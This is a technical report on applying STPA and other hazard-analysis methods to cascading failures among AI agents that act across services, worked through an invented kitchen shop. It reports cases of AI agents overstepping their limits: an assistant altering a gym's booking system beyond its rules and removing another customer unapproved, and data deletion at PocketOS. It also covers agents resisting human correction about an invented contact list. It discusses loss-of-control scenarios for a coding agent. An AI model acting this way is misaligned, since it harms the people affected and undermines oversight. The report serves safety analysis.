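# Hazard analysis for cascading failures in AI agents that act across several services

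## What goes wrong when AI agents act across services

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a software loop, in which it plans a step, calls a tool, observes the result and repeats. One agent often works across several services, which are separately run systems such as payments or cloud hosting. It may read a figure from one service and use it to act on another. If the figure is wrong, the action is likely to be wrong too, and its effects can show up in a third service, where another agent takes them as fact. This is a cascading failure, in which one wrong action or output causes more of them in other agents or services. Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, ideally done before the system is in use. Engineers already use it for aircraft, spacecraft and power plants.

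### The agent loop and the tool call

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a three-step loop. The model plans how to make progress on its task, acts on its environment with its tools, and observes the outcome before starting again. Unlike a fixed sequence of prompts, an agent can change course after seeing what happened.

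A language model only produces output such as text, so the "act" step needs other software. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes the exchange. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software, usually the developer's own, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then receives the whole conversation again and produces either another request or a final answer. For a refund, the request might contain an order number and an amount, which the software forwards to the payments company before receiving a line of confirmation.

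Some tools only fetch information, while others change something outside the conversation, for example by sending an email or updating a record. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved, and it could not undo the change. The damage can be far greater, as when an agent deleted data at the software company PocketOS.

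The model's only information about the current state of a service is what enters its conversation. For example, a day-old stock count looks the same as a fresh one unless the software attaches the time.

Mistakes are hard to catch when an agent uses data from one service to act on another. Suppose an agent asks an inventory service for a count, receives "12 units", and then orders several hundred from a supplier. The supplier's system can check that the order is well formed and comes from an account with permission to buy, but it can't check the count behind the order. The inventory service has no record that its count led to a purchase, which leaves the agent's conversation as the only link between the two.

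Adding a second agent lengthens the chain. Reid and colleagues treat any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including messages, calls between programs and files that both can read and write. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, describes how a mistake by one agent can grow as later agents rely on it without question.

Reid and colleagues recount a real case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. Four agents were organising an event when one of them, running OpenAI's o3 model, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked an agent running Claude Sonnet to look the list up. That agent created an empty file with the list's name in the shared file system, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four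 agents searched for four days, each using more than eight hours of running time, while people repeatedly told them that there was no list.

Few cascading failures among AI agents have been documented. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists cascading failures eighth among ten security risks. It gives a named incident for six of the ten, but not for cascading failures. One reason may be that few companies have yet built systems in which such failures could spread far. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them by design, except in coding tools that start their own helper agents.

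### An invented shop and its bad Tuesday

This example uses a fictional shop that sells kitchen goods online, and all its figures are invented. Four agents run the shop's daily business, with one person on call. Between them, the agents use five services: payments, inventory, the suppliers' ordering systems, a cloud platform that hosts the website, and messaging, which carries both customers' mail and the agents' messages to one another.

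| Who | Reads | May do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator agent | Reports from the other agents, over messaging | Send tasks to the other agents |
| Support agent | Customers' messages; inventory | Refund orders through payments; write to customers |
| Stock agent | Inventory | Place orders with suppliers |
| Operations agent | Net sales, from payments | Add or remove servers on the cloud platform |
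| Person on call | Alerts, over messaging | Stop any agent; overrule it in any service |

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this layout a centralised orchestrator with specialised delegates and points out that the delegates generally cannot see the whole task.

On Monday evening a delivery of 400 kettles reaches the warehouse, but the update to the inventory service fails, so the service shows 12 kettles when the shelves hold 412. At this point, 62 customers have paid for a kettle and are waiting for it.

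At nine on Tuesday the stock agent reads the stock count as 12. Its instructions are to keep 400 kettles, about ten days' sales, beyond those already sold. With 62 already sold, it orders 400 − (12 − 62) = 450. With the true count of 412, it would have ordered 400 − (412 − 62) = 50. The order is 400 too large because a delivery of 400 is missing from the records.

The supplier needs two weeks. The stock agent reports the shortage and the date to the coordinator, which passes both to the support agent along with the shop's standing rule that any order that cannot go out within a week is refunded. The support agent checks the inventory service itself and finds 12 kettles, but this does not independently confirm the shortage, because the stock agent's report was based on the same number. The support agent then keeps the 12 oldest orders, refunds the other 50 and writes to apologise.

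By noon the payments service has recorded 50 refunds and 100 sales across the whole shop, the usual number of sales for a morning. The operations agent books servers for the evening in proportion to net sales, which appear to have halved, so it books four instead of the usual eight. The usual number of people visit that evening, so the site slows down and some of them leave before paying. Sales then actually fall, and the cut looks justified when judged by Wednesday's figures.

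The person on call learns of all this from complaints about the slow site. Alerts go out only when a service stops responding or an agent reports an error, and neither has happened. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can pass through a system of agents faster than a human can intervene. In this case the person had most of a day to intervene, but nothing prompted them to look.

Every agent acted reasonably on the information it had. If the warehouse had held 12 kettles, an order for 450 would have been correct and the refunds fair. Four servers would have been enough if demand had halved. The support agent never sent the operations agent a message. The refunds reached the operations agent through the payments service, so a diagram of which agents talk to each other would show no link between the two. A company that has never deliberately connected its agents can still have this problem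 if they read and write the same records.

The earlier report by Reid and colleagues gives similar invented cases. In one, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", and the purchasing, production and shipping agents all commit money based on the inflated figure. In another, no agent misreads anything, but a forecast of surging demand leads one agent to order heavily and another to raise prices by 250%, and the high prices eliminate the demand that the stock was meant to meet.

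A good purchasing clerk would have remembered Monday's delivery and called the warehouse. Greater ability alone would not let the shop's stock agent do the same, because it reads only the inventory service and has no delivery record to consult or means of calling. Agents do sometimes catch errors that others pass to them, but Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak on a chain of planning, executing and reviewing agents, in which later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier mistakes. More capable models may well do better.

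### Why testing each agent alone misses the failure

Suppose the shop's developers had tested the agents one at a time. They would have checked that the stock agent ordered the right quantity when given a low count, that the support agent refunded the right customers when told about a long delay, and that the operations agent saved money on servers when shown a fall in sales. All three agents would have passed, and Tuesday's cascade consisted entirely of behaviour that these tests would have approved.

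The tests took each agent's input as given, but in the running shop the inputs came from a faulty record and the other agents' actions. Reid and colleagues make the general point that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for safety engineers, lists the assumptions behind studying parts separately and adding up the results. The parts must work independently and behave the same alone as they do together. They must have no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and engineers must be able to examine their interactions in pairs. The shop doesn't meet most of these assumptions. For example, its refunds change the figure that sets the number of servers, and the number of servers changes sales.

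Leveson and Thomas also collect accidents in which no part failed. A car rental company in Washington state fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Parked cars on ferries move with their engines off, so the device disabled them, and the ferries were stuck until tow trucks could clear the decks. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is more like the stale stock count. When the spacecraft deployed its legs, their sensors falsely signalled touchdown. The software shut down the engines, as it should after a landing, but the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface.

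Tests of single agents are still useful when combined with information about how the agents are connected. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in groups of agents that were answering questions, and compared each run with a matching run without the error. An agent might adopt, revise or reject an error, and very different histories could end in the same final answer. How easily one agent was misled did not determine how the group would respond. But when the researchers measured each agent's response to errors and combined the measurements along the paths by which work passed between agents, their predictions of the group's susceptibility had a rank correlation of 0.84 with what they observed, against 0.47 for direct regression. The experiments covered wrong answers but not purchases or refunds, which continue to have effects after the conversation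 ends.

### What a hazard analysis adds before deployment

Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system by assembling all the agents in a controlled environment, running them over many rounds, and injecting faults such as corrupted outputs and delayed responses. The shop should do this, but the test requires a system that already runs, and somebody has to decide which faults to inject. A team that never thought of a failed inventory update would probably not test for one.

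Hazard analysis starts with the harm. Leveson and Thomas define a loss as anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, including death, injury, and lost money, reputation or customer satisfaction. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. For example, a release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant is a hazard. Whether it kills anyone depends partly on the wind, which the plant's engineers do not control, so they concentrate on preventing the release.

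One hazard for the shop is owing suppliers for more goods than it can expect to sell. The 400 extra kettles may cost the shop nothing if a television cook praises the kettle on Wednesday, but the hazard still existed because the shop had no control over whether that would happen. The stale inventory figure is a cause of the hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn against confusing hazards with their causes, since an analyst who starts from one known cause tends to overlook others. Here, other possible causes include an agent sending the same order twice or the coordinator garbling a message.

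The analyst works back from each hazard to the actions that could produce it. For example, a refund could cause the shop to cancel an order it could have filled. The analyst therefore asks when a refund would be wrong, what information the support agent would have in its conversation at that moment, and where that information came from. These questions lead to the inventory service and the age of its figures, even if nobody has yet imagined a failed update. Answering them requires only a description of the planned system, so the shop can still change the design easily. It could require a time on every stock figure, for instance, and add an out-of-date count to its tests.

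The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, calls traditional component-level analysis "insufficient" because security risks often emerge from interactions among models, people, data and tools. The agencies advise organisations to apply System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis method that Leveson and Thomas teach, both to systems already in operation and to those that exist only as designs.

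## Choosing a hazard analysis method

Engineers had practiced hazard analysis for about fifty years before STPA appeared, and they still use most of the older methods. Site reliability engineers at Google describe any hazard analysis method as having three parts: a way to model the system, a theory of how problems occur, and a way to search for them.

The theory shapes the other two parts. A team that believes accidents come from broken components will model the system as a set of components and look for ways each could break. In the kettle example, that team might find the failed inventory update and stop there, since nothing else in the shop broke.

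### Five methods and their theories of accidents

| Method | Model of the system | Theory of accidents | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | A list of parts | A part fails and the effects spread | Forward from each failure to its effects |
| Fault tree analysis | A tree of events below one unwanted event | Failures combine | Backward from the unwanted event to its causes |
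| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | A design split into sections, each with an intended behaviour | Something departs from the intended behaviour | Keywords such as "less" or "late", applied to each section |
| STPA | Controllers, their actions and the feedback they receive | Control over the system is inadequate | From losses to unsafe actions, then to their causes |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Activities and what each needs from the others | Ordinary variations reinforce one another | Along the links between activities |

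FMEA dates back to a 1949 US military procedure. Analysts list the parts of a system and the ways each could fail, called failure modes. They then trace the effects of each failure on the part itself, the next level up and the whole system.

H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1962 for the Minuteman missile's launch controls. The analyst picks one unwanted event and works back through its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur to produce an event, and an OR gate joins causes that can each produce it alone. If the analyst knows the probabilities of the events at the bottom of the tree, they can calculate the probability of the unwanted event at the top.

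A HAZOP is structured brainstorming. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) explains that a team uses keywords to think of departures from specified behaviour. For the shop, "less" applied to the stock count would quickly suggest a count lower than the real stock. The same keywords would probably not lead the team to the operations agent's cut in servers, because the design itself was wrong and neither the fall in net sales nor the cut departed from it.

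Leveson and Thomas group fault trees and HAZOP together because both trace chains of events that lead to a loss, although a fault tree starts from a failure and HAZOP starts from a deviation. FMEA is also based on the assumption that accidents begin with a failed part.

FRAM, which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, does not assume that anything has failed. Analysts describe each activity by up to six aspects: its input, its output, the conditions that must hold before it starts, the resources it uses, whatever regulates it, and its time limits. They then look for ways normal variation in several activities could combine. Suppose the warehouse staff record deliveries within an hour on quiet days and the next morning on busy ones, and the stock agent sometimes runs early. Each habit is harmless alone, but together they could produce the same count of 12 kettles without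 any failed update.

### STAMP and the four steps of STPA

STPA is based on the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed in the early 2000s. STAMP treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller is a person, program or agent that issues commands, called control actions, to keep a process within limits. The information it receives about the process is called feedback.

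Google's engineers explain the idea with four conditions for control that Leveson took from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a means of acting, a model of the process it controls, and a way to observe that process. The stock agent's goal is to keep 400 spare kettles in the shop, and it acts by placing orders. Its model of the stock is the figure of 12, and it can observe the stock only through the inventory service. On Tuesday the observation was wrong, so the model was wrong too.

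Engineers usually explain an outage as a sequence of failures and try to break the sequence by fixing whatever failed first. The engineers at Google point out that the choice of a first event is subjective. The shop's trouble could have begun when Monday's update failed, when someone gave the stock agent a single source of information, or when someone wrote the refund rule. An analyst using STAMP does not have to choose, because each of these is a weakness in control that the shop could correct.

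STAMP also puts more emphasis on the time before a loss, when a system can remain in a hazardous state for weeks. From nine on Tuesday, the shop owes its supplier for too many kettles, but they take two weeks to arrive, so a person who noticed the hazard might still cancel the order.

Leveson and Thomas stress that STAMP is a set of assumptions about accidents and that an analyst needs a separate method to apply it. STPA is the method for use before an accident. It has four steps:

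1. Define the purpose of the analysis by naming the losses to prevent, the system's boundary, the hazards, and the constraints that would keep the system out of them.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, what each controls, and the actions and feedback between them.
3. Examine each control action to find the contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. These are the unsafe control actions.
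4. Write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a safe one might not take effect.

Component failures still count as causes under STAMP, so Leveson and Thomas argue that a method built on it can include everything the older methods find. They report that STPA did so in every comparison they knew of, but they are advocates of the method and the experiments need a closer look. STPA can include component failures, but a hurried team could still leave some out.

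### Three analyses of the kettle order

An FMEA of the shop would have a row for the inventory service, with "fails to record a delivery" as a failure mode. The immediate effect is a low count, and the effect one level up is an order that is too large. Many teams then score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often the failure occurs and for how hard it is to detect. They multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. Here are two invented rows:

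| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory service fails to record a delivery | 8 | 3 | 4 | 8 × 3 × 4 = 96 |
| Messaging service delivers a customer's mail an hour late | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 × 8 × 6 = 96 |

The two failures have the same priority number, but few shop owners would consider an occasional order for hundreds of unwanted kettles equal to a frequent delay in the mail. Multiplying the scores would make sense if an 8 for severity meant four times as much harm as a 2, but the scores are only rankings. In 2019, the US and German car industries' joint FMEA handbook replaced the priority number with a rating of how much a failure needs action. The detection score is also optimistic. The team chose a 4 because anyone who walked into the warehouse would see the kettles, but nobody had a reason to go there on Tuesday.

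The number also doesn't show where the error goes next. Analysts doing an FMEA usually consider one failure at a time and assume that every input to the part under study is correct, including commands from software. They would therefore assume the count is correct when filling in the stock agent's own row. The support agent's refunds and the operations agent's server cut have no rows, because both agents worked properly on the figures they received. A careful analyst could trace the error in the inventory row through all three agents, but nothing in the worksheet prompts this.

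For the fault tree, suppose the shop adds two checking agents that review every large order before it goes out. The unwanted event is "a bad order reaches the supplier". An AND gate joins three events that must all happen: the stock agent proposes a bad order, the first checker misses it, and the second checker misses it. Below the bad proposal, an OR gate joins its possible causes, such as a wrong count, an arithmetic mistake or an order sent twice.

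The tree makes it possible to estimate what the second checker is worth. If each checker misses 5% of bad orders and the misses are independent, both miss

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

Independence is doubtful if both checkers run the same language model. Reliability engineers have a simple correction called the beta factor model, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, describes in a risk assessment handbook as useful when data on shared failures are scarce. It splits each part's failures into a fraction β that strikes every part in the group at once and a remainder that strikes each part separately. If half of each checker's misses are shared, β is 0.5, and both miss about

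(0.5 × 0.05) + (0.5 × 0.05)² = 0.025 + 0.000625 ≈ 2.6%.

About 26 of every 1,000 bad orders would get through, roughly ten times the two or three the shop expected. A third checker on the same model would barely help, because it would also miss the 2.5% of bad orders that the first two both miss for the same reason.

The value of one half is an assumption, and it would be high for hardware. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives a usual range of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, with higher values when the components share a design, an environment or maintenance. We assume a higher value here because two copies of the same language model share nearly everything except the text they receive.

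Some evidence suggests that different models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, rather than the one-third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This rate of agreement among wrong answers is related to β but is not the same quantity.

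A checker may also be more likely to miss an agent's mistakes if both run the same model. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. All six were more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high.

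Adding a review by a different model seems to help somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in programs and documents. Two reviews by the model that had written them caught 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another company's model caught 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may have come from a better reviewer. The study was small, and Song could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews.

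Redundancy can be worth having even when failures overlap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. This time coding agents produced 48 usable versions, which the researchers ran on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. A majority vote among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Similarly, the shop's second checker cuts the share of missed orders from 5% to 2.6%, which may justify its cost.

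A team can measure the overlap by giving both checkers the same planted errors. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) adds a manual inspection of the underlying faults, since failures that look different may have one cause. The planted errors need to include bad data as well as bad reasoning. On Tuesday, two checkers that looked up the stock would both have read 12 kettles and approved the order for 450. The miss rate for that error would be close to 100%, whichever models the checkers ran. A fault tree can show this shared cause by placing the faulty count under both checkers, but only if the analyst already knows both read the same service.

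With STPA, the analyst starts from the hazard of owing suppliers for more goods than the shop can expect to sell. The stock agent's control action is to place an order, which is unsafe when the goods are already in the warehouse. The analyst then asks why a properly working agent would place that order. One possible reason is that its feedback from the inventory service omits a delivery, so stock appears low. Any checking agents are controllers too, so the analyst asks what feedback they receive and finds that it comes from the same inventory service.

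Asking the same questions about refunds and server changes reveals the rest of Tuesday's cascade. The shop could then hold large orders and refunds until someone confirms the latest deliveries, and give the operations agent a count of visitors, which refunds do not affect.

STPA does not estimate how likely any of this is, or how much a second checker would help. The comparison also slightly favors STPA over the older methods, because the example was built around a failure that crosses several agents. If the shop were mainly worried about a payments service going offline, an FMEA would find that failure with less work.

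### The choice of methods for a coding agent

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, had to choose a hazard analysis method for an AI coding agent inside a company that develops advanced AI. They wanted to know how people could lose the ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They reconstructed a generic version of such a company from public documents.

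They first ruled out a purely numerical approach because there is no agreed way to divide such a loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred from which to estimate a rate, and tests of how models tend to behave are still immature. They set aside fault trees because these trace harm to failed components and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may lack. They judged that HAZOP needs well-defined process steps with a clear design intent, and that FMEA is less suited to risks that arise between components. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) gives a similar reason for using STPA on advanced AI.

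Some of these objections do not apply to the shop. Its refunds and orders are discrete events with clear purposes, and it could count how often inventory updates fail.

Carlucci and colleagues chose STPA, FRAM and Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA). STECA is for when a system exists mainly as a written description of who will control what. The analyst checks whether each control loop in the description is complete, whether someone holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate.

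Carlucci and colleagues applied STECA to a description compiled from developers' published safety frameworks, related company reports and current law. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Four control actions, including pausing or restricting the agent, had no named person or team to carry them out. The documents named someone who could expand the agent's use before a full audit but no one who could reduce it. These are gaps in the public record, and the researchers note that companies may have filled them internally.

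For STPA, they drew a control structure with three controllers: the safety and security team, the software engineers, and the agent itself. They examined seven control actions, wrote about 250 loss scenarios with a language model's help, and grouped them into about 30 general types. In one scenario, every component works and the safety team correctly sees that it must stop the agent, but the company's approval procedure takes so long that the harm is already done.

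The FRAM analysis yielded four patterns in which safeguards weaken during normal work. In one, permissions, review rules and alert settings loosen over months under the same pressure for speed, so safeguards meant to back each other up weaken together. This resembles the case of the two checking agents that miss the same errors, except that the common cause here is an organisation's habits. In another pattern, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation of its code before the code itself, and so tends to confirm what the agent intended rather than judge the code independently.

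All three methods involve judgement about what counts as a loss, where the system ends and who is a controller. The scores in an FMEA and the branches of a fault tree also depend on judgement. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and list different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which are useful partly because they make such judgements open to audit. Because analysts can differ, one team's list of hazards should not be taken as complete.

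The study shows that the three methods yield different kinds of findings when applied to the same system. It did not test the older methods, so it cannot show that they would have missed those findings. It also lacked the operational data to confirm that the problems occur in practice.

### When the older methods are the better choice

Leveson and Thomas accept that the assumptions behind the older methods hold, or nearly hold, for the electromechanical systems that engineers used to build. A pump or a disk drive fails in a limited number of known ways, and its failures are frequent and regular enough to count. The shop's cloud platform runs on such equipment. For a disk failure or a lost network connection, an FMEA is quick and gives the team a clear record of the effects.

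Fault trees can also help someone decide whether a system is safe enough, because they can show whether a design meets a numerical limit on the probability of failure. They spread through civil aviation after the US Federal Aviation Administration adopted such limits for aircraft systems in 1970. A list of loss scenarios cannot show whether a design meets a numerical limit, or whether money is better spent on a second checking agent or on a more reliable inventory service. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their findings because they lacked data on frequency and consequences.

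NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) says that an early risk calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success. The result discouraged the agency from further quantitative work, and it relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the Challenger accident in 1986. After the accident, it placed more value on fault trees and quantified risk.

Leveson and Thomas object that software and people do not fail at random, so a failure probability for them has little meaning. With a language model, however, a team can measure how often a checking agent fails by running it on a thousand bad orders and counting the misses. That miss rate describes those orders and that version of the model. It may change when the supplier updates the model, or when the shop receives orders with a kind of error that the test left out. A fault tree that uses a measured miss rate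 of 5% is therefore useful for comparing two designs, but much less reliable as a forecast.

### Combining methods

Combining methods makes sense when one raises a question that another can answer. For example, a team might find through STPA that a bad order depends on two checkers, then use a small fault tree to test how much the checkers' shared model matters. A team that starts with a fault tree and puts "wrong stock count" at the bottom can use STPA to find out how the count might be wrong and which other agents rely on it.

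Carlucci and colleagues suggest using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM as a system moves from early concept to daily operation. They ran the three methods in parallel, so they did not test this order. FRAM also needed some adaptation because it normally treats technology as steady and people as variable, but an AI agent's output varies considerably. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it is poorly suited to analyzing an agent that deliberately evades its safeguards.

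A small company does not need all of these methods. The shop could start with STPA for the actions that spend money or are hard to undo, which are refunds, supplier orders and server changes. A short FMEA would cover outages in the five services. Fault trees can wait until the shop has a specific choice to make and some failure counts to put in them. FRAM is best done after the agents have been running for a few months, because it depends on watching how people and agents work in practice, including how late the warehouse staff record a delivery on a busy day.

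## Setting the boundary and drawing the control structure

Before examining the shop's refunds, supplier orders and server changes, the analyst completes the first two steps of STPA, which are deciding which outcomes to prevent and drawing a diagram of who controls what. The later steps cover only what is in the diagram, so if it leaves out a way for the operations agent to issue refunds, the analyst will not consider when those refunds would be wrong.

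### Losses, hazards and constraints

Leveson and Thomas start by having the analyst list the stakeholders, ask what each one values, and rewrite each value as a loss. The shop's owner would probably think of money and customers straight away. Suppliers are easier to forget, but one that ships 450 kettles on credit has a stake in whether the shop can pay.

| Stakeholder | What they value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
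| Owner | A profitable shop | L-1: The shop loses money |
| Customers | Receiving what they ordered | L-2: Customers go without goods they ordered |
| Suppliers | Payment | L-3: A supplier goes unpaid |

Losses, like hazards, should not mention causes, so "The support agent misreads a message" would be a poor entry.

The analyst then asks which states of the whole shop would lead to these losses in bad enough circumstances. These states are the hazards, and inverting each one gives a constraint.

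| Hazard | Losses | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The shop owes suppliers for more goods than it can expect to sell | L-1, L-3 | SC-1: The shop must keep what it owes within what it can expect to sell |
| H-2: The shop has cancelled an order it could have filled | L-1, L-2 | SC-2: The shop must not cancel an order it can fill |
| H-3: The shop has too few servers for its visitors | L-1 | SC-3: The shop must run enough servers for its visitors |

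"The shop owes money to suppliers" can't be a hazard, because a shop that buys on credit is always in that state. Leveson and Thomas give the similar example of an aircraft in flight, which could crash but has to fly to be useful. "The shop places an unsafe order" doesn't work either, because it doesn't say what makes an order unsafe.

They suggest merging hazards once there are more than seven to ten, but far fewer can be enough. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes an analysis of how Google Maps shows road closures. The analysis had three losses and only one hazard, which was that the map did not match the closures an outside supplier had reported.

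A constraint specifies what must be true and leaves open how to achieve it. "A person must approve every order above 100 units" is a solution, and choosing it now could hide a better one. Leveson and Thomas also write constraints for what must happen once a hazard has occurred. For H-1, such a constraint might be that if the shop owes for too many goods, someone must find out while the supplier will still cancel. On Tuesday there was enough time to find out, but nobody was responsible for checking.

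In a larger analysis, it can help to split a hazard by what the shop would have to control to prevent it. For H-1, that includes the size of each order and the number of open orders for the same goods. The number of open orders matters for the stock agent.

### Where the shop's system ends

Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the boundary around the parts the designers have some control over. For the shop, these are the four agents with their instructions and credentials, the person on call, the warehouse staff's routine for recording deliveries, and the shop's own accounts with the five services. Demand for kettles and the payments company's internal software are outside. The inventory service's code is also outside because the shop can't rewrite it, but the shop can read a figure back after each update to see whether the update worked, so that check is inside the boundary.

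Other people's agents make the boundary harder to place. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Basis for trust | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | It knows where every agent came from | The shop's own four agents |
| Federated governance | Several organisations under agreed rules | The shared rules and whoever runs them | A wholesale marketplace where buyers' and suppliers' agents trade |
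| Open environments | No central authority | Checking each interaction, or no trust at all | A customer's personal agent that writes to the support agent |

A single outside agent is enough to change a system's tier. Reid and colleagues warn that companies may wrongly place a system under singular governance because they built it to deal with human customers and suppliers. If a customer starts using an AI browser, or a supplier puts an agent on its order desk, the system gains an agent that the company does not govern. Reid and colleagues also say that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there, but their warning suggests that a customer's actions can move it into another tier without its choosing. A shop that takes mail from the public should assume that agents write some of it. Renting a language model from an AI vendor does not change the tier in their scheme, because they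 treat the company and the vendor as jointly deploying one agent.

The tier affects what the analyst can usefully draw. For its own agents, the shop can add any missing control or feedback path. In a marketplace, the analyst should draw the operator as a controller above both the shop's agent and the supplier's, and the shop can rely only on the feedback that the rules require the supplier to give. A customer's agent has no controller that the shop can appeal to, so the analyst can draw it outside the boundary, as a source of messages that may be false, and constrain what the support agent does with them. For instance, the support agent might have to look up an order itself before refunding it.

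### The control loop and an agent's process model

Every controller in the drawing sends control actions to a process and receives feedback about it, forming a loop. The controller contains a process model, which represents the process, and a control algorithm, which picks the next action. In ordinary software the algorithm is code. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that STPA can narrow a search from millions of lines of code to a few hundred, because the scenarios point to the lines where the bad decision happens. An agent's decision to refund an order comes from a trained model and written instructions, not from specific lines of code, so the analyst has to rely more on the information that reaches the agent and the actions open to it.

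The four conditions for control are a quick way to check a loop before drawing it, and Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, recommend them as a checklist. Here they are for two of the shop's controllers:

| Condition | Operations agent | Person on call |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Enough servers for the evening, at low cost | No serious harm from the agents |
| Action | Adds and removes servers | Stops any agent and overrules it in any service |
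| Model | Visitors rise and fall with net sales | All is well unless an alert arrives |
| Observability | Net sales | Alerts about stopped services and reported errors |

The operations agent and the person on call both have a sensible goal and enough power to pursue it. Their problems are in the last two rows. The agent's model is wrong from the start, because refunds lower net sales without driving visitors away. The person's model would be reasonable if the alerts covered more.

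Leveson (2012) writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that an effective process model contains the relationships that should hold among the variables, the current state, and the ways the state can change. A thermostat needs little more than the room temperature, the target and one or two rules. In a language-model agent, the parts of the process model are in several places. The instructions contain the shop's rules, training supplies general knowledge of how shops work, and the conversation and any memory files hold the current state.

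The current state is the part most likely to be wrong. A stock count enters the conversation when the agent calls the tool and stays unchanged while kettles sell. An agent that reads the count at nine and places an order at eleven is using a two-hour-old figure, even if the inventory service was accurate at nine. Agents can also lose track of important context as an interaction grows, as Reid and colleagues note, so a figure may be in the conversation and still have no effect on the decision.

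The model can also be incomplete. The stock agent reads the inventory service, which lists goods in the warehouse but not goods on order. The agent's only record of Tuesday's order for 450 kettles is its own conversation. If the shop starts a fresh conversation on Wednesday and there have been no new sales, the agent finds 12 kettles in the inventory and 12 unfilled orders, since the support agent has refunded the other 50. It then orders 400 − (12 − 12) = 400 more. The shop now has 850 kettles on order and 412 on its shelves. An accurate count of 412 would have prevented this repeat order. But if the warehouse had really held only 12 kettles, the count would have been accurate and the agent would still have ordered twice.

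Finally, another agent may have written part of the model. In the AI Village case, four agents came to believe that an invented contact list was real because of an empty file. Reid and colleagues think the agents resisted correction partly because persistent memory and file storage kept anchoring them to the false belief. They suggest labelling shared files with who created them and on what evidence. The control structure should include the same information. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the general rule that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". A memory file counts as feedback only if whoever wrote it had observed the process. Otherwise it only records an agent's beliefs, and rereading it adds no evidence.

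### Agents that control and are controlled

A control structure puts higher authority at the top, so control actions run down the page and feedback runs up. Most boxes in the middle are both controllers and controlled processes. Leveson and Thomas give the example of aircraft automation, which controls the aircraft's systems and is controlled by the flight crew. Similarly, the shop's support agent controls refunds and takes tasks from the coordinator, which works under instructions the owner wrote.

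Who controls whom is not always obvious. The stock agent's report of a shortage led to 50 refunds, but the stock agent has no authority over the support agent. Leveson and Thomas say that control involves pursuing a goal, supervising others and having authority over them, and that triggering a response is not enough. A pilot who declares an emergency can make air traffic control respond without being in charge of it. By this test, the stock agent's report is feedback to the coordinator.

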